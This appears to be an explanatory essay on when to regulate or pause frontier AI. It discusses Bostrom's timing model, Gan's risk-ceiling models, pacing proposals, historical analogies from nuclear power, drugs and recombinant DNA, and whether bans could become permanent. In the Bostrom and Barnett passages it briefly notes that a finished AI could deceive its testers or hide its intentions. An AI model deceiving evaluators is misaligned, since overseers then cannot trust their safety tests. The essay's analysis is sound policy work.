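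In this model, the best plan often includes a pause of a few months or years after the system exists. If people can also control the pace of development before that point, speeding it up is often best, because safety research becomes much more productive once the system exists. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The slogan follows almost directly from Bostrom's assumption about when safety research is most productive. That assumption is plausible, because engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from a plan for one. But a finished system could deceive the people testing it, and someone could steal it during the pause. Bostrom also warns that the world may become more dangerous once such systems are close, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons.

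He also considers a pause whose length depends on safety tests. In this version, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe passes each test four times out of five, so one pass is weak evidence of safety. Repeated tests still help, because developers can release a system that keeps passing and hold back one that keeps failing. Like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, this approach works only if the people in charge respond to the results.

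Bostrom's model gives some support to the complaint that limits on training are premature. It does not support people who oppose any power to delay a release, because he thinks a pause would help most at the point of release.

### How a pause could make things worse

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to support a later one that they need. A badly written law could fill safety teams' time with paperwork. Developers could move to countries that take less care, or a military exemption could shift the work from civilian laboratories to secret ones.

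Some of the dangers of a pause would appear only when it ended. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, developers could suddenly train much more powerful systems, and society would have had no chance to adjust to the steps in between. The pause might also never end, because each generation of leaders could find its own reasons to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who always puts off getting into cold water.

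He gives no probabilities for the items on his list, so it cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also grants that an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could still bring more money for safety research.

The risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using its head start to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is currently only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, which also makes it more likely to continue after it has served its purpose. He says a law permitting development once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory, but lawmakers would struggle to write precise enough standards.

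An international ban could stop developers from evading restrictions by moving abroad, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban was a mistake. Bostrom is more open to a short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

### What the calculation leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström says the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström first objects that Bostrom counts only people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

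Bostrom acknowledges in an introductory note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect which date is best overall, and the paper does not recommend any policy. Häggström objects that this lets Bostrom retreat to the narrow calculation whenever someone criticises the broad message. The objection has some force, because the abstract compares developing superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition, which a hurried reader could easily take as advice to go ahead.

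A defender could reply that governments mostly serve people who are already alive, so it helps to know what is best for them. But even people who care mainly about the living may want humanity to continue. Bostrom notes that his risk of universal death could also represent the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. His first model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about later generations has reason to think the first is even worse.

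Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to superintelligence, but he doesn't demand unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. A ban would also affect people who had not agreed to it, including the old and the sick, for whom Bostrom thinks an early launch is often best. Unlike extinction, though, a delay can be reversed if its survivors change their minds.

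His other main objection is that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He expects most would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If so, a government that launched superintelligence for their benefit would be overruling them. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but only for relatives who are already alive. He thinks this concern roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

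The model also leaves out some possible outcomes. Death is the worst outcome in it, but people could survive in conditions worse than death under an AI or someone who controlled one. The model assumes that everyone who survives a successful launch gets the 1,400 years, although the first treatments might go only to the rich. That could weaken Bostrom's argument that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the poor have less to lose from launching early but gain from it only if the treatments reach them.

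Bostrom accepts that ordinary medical research or AI weaker than superintelligence could produce treatments for ageing, which would make long delays much less harmful. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. But he treats this as a special case and does not estimate how likely it is.

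### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's result depends on AI bringing longer lives rather than just more wealth. He cites *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

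Suppose AI increases consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. Another year of AI is then worthwhile only if people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption, because the percentage gain is ten times the percentage risk. Suppose people today value it at six times their consumption. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so this number rises toward ten.

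If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the model has them stop using AI after 40 years, at a total extinction risk of about 33 percent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI makes them live longer. A rich person may have little use for a second car but still badly want another ten years of life. Someone who expects AI mainly to make goods cheaper and software faster therefore has much less reason to hurry than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

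### Proposals for pacing the frontier

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published several ways to slow it down. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for regulating the companies:

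- A temporary pause, during which companies may use their computers only to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company must publish.
- A rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A cap on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which outside assessors would estimate.

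The group considers the risk cap the best of these if governments can make it work. A company could meet it with safer designs or better monitoring instead of slowing down. Fixed shares of computing power, by contrast, would cause most of the delay while AI is still relatively weak, when extra time is worth less than it would be later.

The cap is also the easiest to abuse. It depends on the assessors' judgement, so companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The group also admits that 1 percent a month is enormous. American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, even though such a failure would be far less serious than losing control of AI.

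The proposals are for the period when AI can fully automate software engineering. Group members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would clearly be good today, but all support trying moderate ones. They estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so the United States could not delay alone for much longer than that without losing its lead.

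### Promising both safety and speed

A government that set the pace of its AI companies would probably want to promise that the risk in any month will stay below a ceiling and that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year late. Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the government can guarantee both only if safety research is productive enough.

In the model, a company divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later system. The time needed to bring the final system under the ceiling is at least

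minimum months = ln(danger without safety research ÷ ceiling) ÷ fastest monthly gain in safety knowledge

In Gan's example, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research. Each gain of 0.69 in safety knowledge halves the danger, so the company needs a gain of about 4.05, the natural logarithm of 57, which amounts to almost six halvings. Even if it put all its computing power into safety, it would gain only 0.236 a month and need about 17 months.

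Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the second promise allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months spent only on safety research would not be enough, and the government would have to break one of its promises.

Gan then looks for a plan that keeps both. For the first year, the company does only safety research. Its computing power quadruples over that year, so it then needs only one-eighth of its computers, instead of half, to do the development it would have done at full speed. It uses the rest for more safety research. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Between 57 and 69 percent, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

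At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have received over five years. They receive no services for the first 30 months, and a company with investors to repay might not survive that delay.

Better evidence would reduce the loss of services needed to keep the promises. If the government could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, customers would lose only 4.1 percent of five-year services under a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research, and the remaining risk would be about 8 percent.

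These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The group offered the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the year of delay as an example, and supposed that a risk cap could lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent.

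Gan's ceiling, a combined danger of about 5 percent a month for three companies, would not by itself keep the total risk low. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The plan's total risk is much lower because its monthly danger is far below the ceiling most of the time. A government that wanted to reassure the public would do better to limit the total risk instead of the monthly danger.

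### When slowing down increases the danger

In Gan's model, some of the AI Futures Project's proposals make catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing. Companies spend more time running each dangerous system and learn nothing that makes the next one safer. The minimum shares of computing power raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that restricts AI research to older models raises it by 16.8 points, because it causes the most delay when the systems are most dangerous.

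A rule that fixes how computing power is divided always causes the same delay, but nobody knows how much danger will remain. A cap on risk limits the danger, but it could delay development for much longer than the government intended. In Gan's main scenario, the cap delays development by a year. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as in that scenario, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

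Gan and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to about when to pause. Gan's plan begins with safety research, while Bostrom would wait until the finished system exists, but Gan's model starts only once AI can automate software engineering, so it does not support a pause before then. Within that model, starting with safety research is best if what researchers learn from early systems still applies to later ones. If instead half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end and safety research becomes three times as productive, the best 12-month pause begins about nine months in, although the gain is small, with a final risk of 27 percent instead of 30.

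The kind of pause Bostrom likes best, by a single leading company, looks weaker once competitors can respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies that complete the same development in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three and served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to about 4 percent. When only one company slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does, and the risk falls much less. The model uses the same example from the AI Futures Project and leaves out foreign companies that no domestic rule would bind.

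### Which inputs drive the disagreement

The table uses Bostrom's formula to show how much each of his assumptions matters. It starts from a risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, with no discounting, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| The risk starts at 80% | 13.8 years | 19% |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 19.5 years | 6% |
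| People give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect later generations | 19.6 years | 6% |

Someone who puts the initial risk at 50 percent and someone who puts it at 80 percent should launch at the same level of risk, a few years apart. The initial risk matters more at the lower end, because someone who puts it at 5 percent should launch at once. What people hope to gain and whom they want to protect make a larger difference. Even a modest concern for later generations doubles the wait and cuts the acceptable risk by two-thirds.

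Evidence can settle only some of this. No experiment will show how much future people matter, and nobody can check the 1,400-year figure until superintelligence exists. But researchers could begin to measure how much safety research reduces danger and how much of what they learn from one generation of AI still applies to the next. Bostrom's waiting times and Gan's promises both depend on these two quantities, which everyone has so far had to guess.

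## What earlier technologies show about regulating early or late

The timing models rely on guesses, so people on both sides of the AI debate also argue from history, and most cite the same four technologies. Opponents of early rules use nuclear power and medicines as warnings. Supporters point to recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), where a pause seems to have done little damage. Both sides cite the internet, which grew quickly under light rules and then caused harms that governments struggled to address.

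### Nuclear power

J. Storrs Hall argues in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power and several other technologies. Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, quotes this line to argue that the law should leave most AI development free by default. A learning curve describes how costs change as an industry gains experience:

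cost ∝ (total output so far)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time total output doubles. At a rate of 20 percent, a plant that first cost 100 would cost 80 after one doubling and 64 after two. The economist John Cochrane (2021) quotes Jason Crawford's review of a book by Jack Devanney. The review gives 10 to 25 percent as the usual range and describes nuclear costs falling rapidly through the 1950s and 1960s. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang 2017) presents data from seven countries in which costs turned sharply upward in the late 1960s and 1970s.

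The reversal was extreme in the United States. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. The table compares this with an industry guideline for new reactors and figures for other technologies from *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960’s* (2017).

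| Technology | Change in cost with each doubling of output |
|---|---|
| US airline travel, 1960 to 2013 | −27% |
| Solar panels | −10% to −47% |
| New reactors, according to the guideline | −6% |
| US reactors, as built | +115% |

Hall thinks the loss was enormous. In *Growth and regulation* (2020), Cochrane relays the estimate that each person would now use about 30 times as much energy, mostly from nuclear plants, if the trend before 1970 had continued. The estimate extrapolates exponential growth for half a century, and Cochrane, who largely shares Hall's view, admits that the damage from regulation is "awfully hard" to quantify. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that rules that kept coal plants running also caused deaths, because air pollution from fossil fuels has killed far more people than nuclear power has.

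Critics of nuclear regulation often blame the American rule, dating from 1971, that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when the doses are already below the legal limits. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose and no dose is entirely safe. Every reduction therefore counts as a benefit, and critics say regulators keep demanding more until nuclear power cannot compete on price.

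ALARA cannot be the whole explanation. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) points out that every country has adopted it, including France, which built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000 for much less than American reactors cost. The US Navy also follows it and has often kept its nuclear shipbuilding on budget.

In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, proposed removing from its rules the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC expects the whole proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. A health physicist told Nuclear News, in *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), that these savings were "quite small" next to operating costs. They are also tiny compared with the price of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which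 Eash-Gates and colleagues put at roughly $25 billion. However, the estimate may miss any effect ALARA had on reactor designs in the 1970s, because existing operators have already built their plants around it.

The case against rules that kept changing during construction is stronger. IFP reports that the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work, which disrupted other crews. A 1980 study attributed a 176 percent increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and mid-1970s to regulation.

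Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision, although the reactor they modelled stayed the same. They could estimate the direct effect of safety regulation only for the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. Safety checks that interrupted construction caused about 30 percent of the increase in that building's cost between 1976 and 2017. IFP mistakenly applies this figure to whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but the containment costs in the study made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total.

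The 30 percent figure leaves out some safety costs, even for the containment building. After 1987, the largest cause of higher costs was a much thicker steel shell, which the manufacturer Westinghouse adopted as part of a design that relies less on operators in an emergency. Other problems had little to do with regulators. Workers at six plants spent more than a quarter of their unproductive time waiting for materials and tools.

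Early plants were also cheap partly because their designers overlooked serious dangers. According to IFP, American reactor designers did not consider earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. Some of the later cost increase therefore paid for protection that the first plants should have had.

Comparing countries helps to separate the effect of nuclear technology on costs from the effect of American regulation. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found much milder increases in many countries outside the United States, and some declines, and concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object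 that these figures leave out interest and that Lovering and colleagues ignored problems with the French data. Interest matters a great deal when projects run late, and at Vogtle financing nearly doubled the cost. No one has independently audited the figures for South Korea, the country with the clearest decline.

France built its nuclear plants an average of 2.6 years faster than the United States did. The French state utility saved design improvements for the next series of reactors and did not change plants already under construction. This suggests that unstable rules did more damage than strict ones.

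Regulators must approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, yet between 1960 and 2013 American airline travel became much cheaper, and deaths per passenger-mile fell by a factor of about 1,000. But Cochrane, who owns a small plane, complains that most light aircraft still in production are 1950s designs because certifying anything new costs so much. The approval system seems to have suited large manufacturers much better than small ones.

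Stable rules can also cause problems. In the 1990s the NRC replaced separate construction and operating licences with a single licence for a complete design, so that requirements would not change during a project. Builders then needed extra approvals whenever they departed from the design. The AP1000, the reactor design used at Vogtle, needed many changes because its parts were too close together to install easily. Its approval also contradicts the investor Elad Gil's claim in *AI Regulation* that the NRC has approved no new reactor design since the 1970s.

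### Medicines

The United States regulated new drugs long before it passed the law that economists usually criticise. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

This requirement kept thalidomide off the American market. A West German company began selling the drug in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve it because the safety evidence was inadequate. Fewer than 20 American cases are known, and they came from samples the company seeking approval had given to doctors or from pills women obtained abroad.

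The thalidomide scandal then helped Congress pass the 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug works. The amendments also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA did not object in time. The scandal was about safety, so it is good evidence for checking safety before release but very weak evidence for requiring proof of effectiveness.

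The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law in a 1973 article. He used the pre-1962 relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict that, without the law, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year for the rest of the decade. They introduced only about 16. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

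Later work suggested that the law did some harm, but less than it had first seemed. The number of new drugs had already started falling before 1962, so a forecast based on earlier years may have been too high. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s, new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research would otherwise have followed the British trend, the law might explain the additional halving in the United States.

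Peltzman also thought that few ineffective drugs had reached the market before 1962. But the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products that it had approved for safety alone, and found about 30 percent ineffective for their claimed uses. His count gives every new drug equal weight, so it cannot show whether patients lost important treatments or near copies of existing ones.

Gil cites medicines to argue against early AI rules, pointing out that companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year when governments relaxed regulation. But the main vaccine trials still enrolled tens of thousands of people, and much of the time saved came from governments paying in advance and companies running several stages at once. The episode therefore supports making regulators faster more than it supports having no regulator.

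Regulators can later approve a drug they once kept off the market. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use during pregnancy, and in 2006 for a type of blood cancer. But patients who could have used it in the meantime lost years of treatment.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and combining bacterial DNA with DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Nobody had yet been hurt, but the biologists feared that the bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

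About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued guidelines on this model. They set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for some experiments and prohibited a few others. Laboratories had to comply to keep their NIH funding, but compliance was voluntary for companies without it.

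The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Genentech, an early biotechnology company founded in 1976, made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the insulin was approved for sale in 1982. The pause therefore did not prevent the industry from developing, although some researchers lost months or years.

It is much harder to tell whether the restrictions prevented any harm. Researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious than the virus itself, which suggested that the original fears had been exaggerated. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the scientists' own restraint may have helped them avoid a heavier and more permanent law. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none.

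People who want a pause on frontier AI can take some encouragement from this case, but it was an easy one. The pause covered only particular experiments. Most of the work took place in universities that depended on public grants, and researchers had little money at stake. Complying with a similar request would cost AI companies far more, and a government could not enforce it by withholding research grants.

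### The internet and social media

American lawmakers deliberately kept early internet rules light. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 1997 the Clinton administration said the private sector should lead the development of online commerce, and the next year Congress temporarily barred most new taxes on internet access.

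American companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook came to dominate much of the internet. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that this owed a lot to American law, because investors would have avoided businesses that anyone could sue over a user's post. But the European Union gave websites fairly similar protection from such lawsuits in 2000 and produced no companies of comparable size. American companies also had more venture capital, leading universities and a large market with a common language. Light rules probably helped, but they cannot explain all of the growth.

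Politicians may also have trusted the internet more than they trust AI. Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation at AEI, suggested in a 2024 interview that the internet's origins in a controlled military project reassured people.

The harms of social media became a major political issue only after billions of people were using it. By then, companies had built their businesses on collecting personal data, foreign governments had used social media to interfere in elections, and parents were worried about its effects on children. Researchers still disagree about how much it harms teenagers' mental health, so part of the delay came from uncertainty about what needed fixing. Even broad political agreement did not always produce a law. In 2024 the US Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill to protect children online, but the House never passed it.

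Governments could still regulate late. The European Union began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation, a strict privacy law, in 2018, and economists have since measured some of its effects. But by 2018, regulators had to change large existing businesses instead of setting the conditions for new ones to grow.

Section 230 was an early law, so the internet is also a poor example of a government simply waiting. Congress wrote it after a New York court treated Prodigy, an online service, as the publisher of a post on its message board. The law now applies to companies whose algorithms choose what billions of people see. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether it protects those recommendations. A permissive law can become as entrenched as a restrictive one. Congress significantly narrowed Section 230 only once in the law's first 28 years, for sex trafficking.

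### What historical analogies can establish

These cases cannot show how often early regulation does more harm than good, because people choose them to support a point. Opponents of AI regulation mention nuclear power much more often than airliners. A fair sample would have to start with a list of new technologies made before anyone knew how they would turn out, including those since forgotten.

Single cases can still refute sweeping claims. Recombinant DNA shows that a precautionary pause can end, and airliners show that a technology can improve under strict approval rules. Thalidomide reached the market even though its makers had the same good reasons to avoid releasing harmful products that Howell argues AI developers already have.

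Estimating how much a rule cost is harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Peltzman projected an earlier trend, while Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison. Their different answers show how much the estimate depends on the choice of baseline. The comparison is even less certain for nuclear power, because foreign reactors differed from American ones in design, ownership and accounting as well as regulation.

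Analogies can also lead lawmakers to prepare for the wrong danger. Howell cites laws that required someone to walk ahead of early cars with a flag. She says lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although a driver could control a car more easily than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch the flag instead of the car, which left them unprepared when the flags disappeared.

None of the four technologies could improve itself, whereas AI may eventually do much of the research that makes AI more capable. Leaving an outdated rule in place would then have worse consequences, and a government that waited for harm to appear would have less time to act. Recombinant bacteria are the closest parallel because they could reproduce after escaping, but biologists could use strains that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Nobody has yet shown how to build an equally dependable weakness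 into a highly capable AI.

### Why some rules were easier to change

The NIH could relax its guidelines without asking Congress, because they were conditions on its own grants. The scientists who had asked for the restrictions also wanted to get back to work, and a few years of contained experiments gave them evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

The NRC had the power to change its rules too, but the public resisted. In 1990 it announced a policy that could exempt slightly radioactive materials from its controls if they exposed people to no more than 1 millirem a year, compared with the roughly 620 the average American receives. People demanded that the commissioners resign or face criminal charges, and the agency suspended the policy.

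Evidence about low doses of radiation has also accumulated slowly. Cancer is common and has many causes, so researchers need very large studies to detect a small effect. Nuclear News reports that two such studies are still under way, and that their results so far support the linear model for some cancers.

The NRC proposed dropping ALARA because President Trump had ordered it to reconsider the principle. It had rejected petitions received in 2015 with similar arguments, and it still says that no alternative to the linear model is ready for use in regulation. Fortune (2026) connects the change to the administration's plan to quadruple nuclear power as AI data centres use more electricity. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objects that the agency confirmed the underlying science while weakening the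 protections. A rule can therefore survive for decades despite complaints about its cost, then become easy to change when a government's priorities change.

Drug regulation became more flexible because patients organised. During the AIDS epidemic, people who expected to die within a few years demanded faster access to experimental treatments. In 1992 the FDA created a route for approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, provided that companies confirmed the results later. Congress also let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications if it met deadlines. Typical approval times fell by about half over the next decade, and companies still had to prove that their drugs were effective.

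AIDS patients could campaign for drugs at the FDA because they knew which ones they were waiting for. Nobody can campaign in the same way for a reactor that no company has designed or a form of AI that nobody has imagined. If regulation closes off open-ended development, the people who lose out may never know, so there will be less pressure to correct the mistake than there was at the FDA.

Updating old rules can take years, even when a government wants to do it. In January 2019 a new law told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to create a licensing system suited to advanced reactors, according to the NRC's *Issuance of a Federal Register Notice Requesting Comments on Proposed Rule*. The agency finished it in 2026. Its chairman told the American Nuclear Society, in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, that the old rules dated from the first wave of reactors, when regulators knew much less.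 Across the federal government, 68 percent of regulations had never been updated, according to a 2017 Deloitte survey cited by Thierer.

The NRC is now trying the kind of expiry dates Dickinson and Frazier recommend for AI laws. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* explains that several existing rules will expire on January 8, 2027, unless the conditions for keeping them are met, and that some future rules will last no more than five years without renewal. The deadlines force the agency to reconsider old requirements, but a useful protection could lapse because nobody renewed it in time.

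## Whether restrictions on AI could become permanent

Ball worried that American statutes might settle a question too early, but other countries need not copy those statutes. Some opponents of AI regulation have a greater fear that a temporary restriction would spread to every country and stay in force long after the reasons for it had gone. They fear that the world might stagnate, or that a government strong enough to enforce the restriction everywhere might become a tyranny that nobody could remove.

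### Why countries copy one another's rules

In *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that regulation in one country can kill a technology even when dozens of other countries compete with it, because elites around the world talk to one another, reach a consensus and press regulators everywhere to follow it. Regulators go along, in his view, because people blame them much more for a failure if they did something different from everyone else. Hanson compares this to bands of foragers, who gossiped about a problem until they agreed and then all did the same thing.

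His main examples are:

- The United States nationalised the radio spectrum after starting with something closer to private property, and almost every other country copied it for decades.
- Most countries copied American rules on aircraft, which Hanson considers excessive.
- Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it did not.
- Regulators almost everywhere blocked public prediction markets, where people bet on future events.
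- Early in 2020 health authorities planned to treat Covid-19 like earlier viruses, then most of them switched to lockdowns and masks at about the same time.

Hanson credits John Nye with another point that fits frontier AI well. Only a few countries can pursue a new technology at first, so they write the first rules, and cautious regulators elsewhere later hesitate to depart from them.

Regulators might also copy a rule because it works. Hanson replies that many of these rules look plainly wrong, and that health authorities changed their positions together without strong new evidence. But some of his examples no longer hold. He complained that every country refused to test Covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, but Britain began infecting volunteers for research in 2021. In 2024, American courts cleared the way for legal betting on elections.

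Hanson's account also gives little reason to expect a rule to be permanent. He concludes that policy varies much more over time than between countries, because elites sometimes change their minds. A worldwide rule against AI might therefore end everywhere at once, but until then nobody could point to a country that had done better without it.

### Human cloning and edited babies

Human cloning is a good test of whether restrictions can become permanent because the restraint has lasted about 30 years. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and in 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding ban on reproductive cloning, or cloning to make a baby. Langlois (2017) describes in *The global governance of human cloning* how the negotiations broke down over research cloning, in which scientists take stem cells from a cloned embryo. Some governments feared that banning only reproductive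 cloning would amount to approving research cloning, while others wanted to pursue the research.

In 2005 the UN settled for an ambiguous, non-binding declaration on human cloning. 84 countries voted in favour, 34 voted against and 37 abstained. A working group at UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, then recommended a treaty in 2008, changed its mind in 2009 and recommended one again in 2010. UNESCO dropped the matter the following year and had made no practical progress when Langlois wrote.

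Nobody has cloned a person, according to *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026). Countries reached much the same rule on reproductive cloning without a treaty, which supports Hanson's argument, and kept to it without a global body to enforce it. They disagreed about research cloning. *Variations and voids* (2004) records that Britain had granted its first licence for it, while many other countries had banned it.

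Advanced AI is more like research cloning than reproductive cloning, because a country that allows it can expect large benefits. Reproductive cloning offers a country very little, and Langlois reports that even most people who favour it in principle agree it would be unsafe to try now. The absence of reproductive cloning shows that countries can keep to a rule when few people want to break it.

Genetic editing of embryos is a real case of defection from a restriction. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (2020) cites a survey of 39 countries, of which 25 banned the practice by law, four banned it through guidelines, nine had ambiguous rules and one restricted it. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) also describes a patchwork of rules with gaps.

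China was one of the countries that relied on guidelines. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos to protect the resulting children from HIV. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025) describes condemnation at home and abroad. Leading scientists called for a moratorium. China later imprisoned He Jiankui, and his violation seems to have strengthened the rule against such editing.

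Governments can hide violations of a ban for much longer than He Jiankui hid his gene-edited babies. The Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and secretly went on developing them. A single violation would also matter more for AI than for gene editing, because anyone who obtained a forbidden AI model could copy it around the world, whereas an edited baby does not change what everyone else can do.

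### The police-state argument

A ban on AI might have to prevent nearly every violation. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that this would eventually require a worldwide police state. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date.

Barnett describes three ways restrictions on AI could become permanent. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, as many have done for human cloning. They could extend a temporary ban, as Germany did after suspending some nuclear power for three months in 2011. Or they could set a standard that nobody can meet. Barnett doubts, for example, that any developer could prove within decades that its AI was not hiding its intentions. Bostrom warns that AI's power could jump suddenly when a long pause ends, and governments might keep putting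 off the end of a pause for fear of that jump.

He then argues that a ban would become harder to enforce every year, because the cost of training AI keeps falling:

years until affordable = log₂(cost now ÷ affordable cost) ÷ halvings per year

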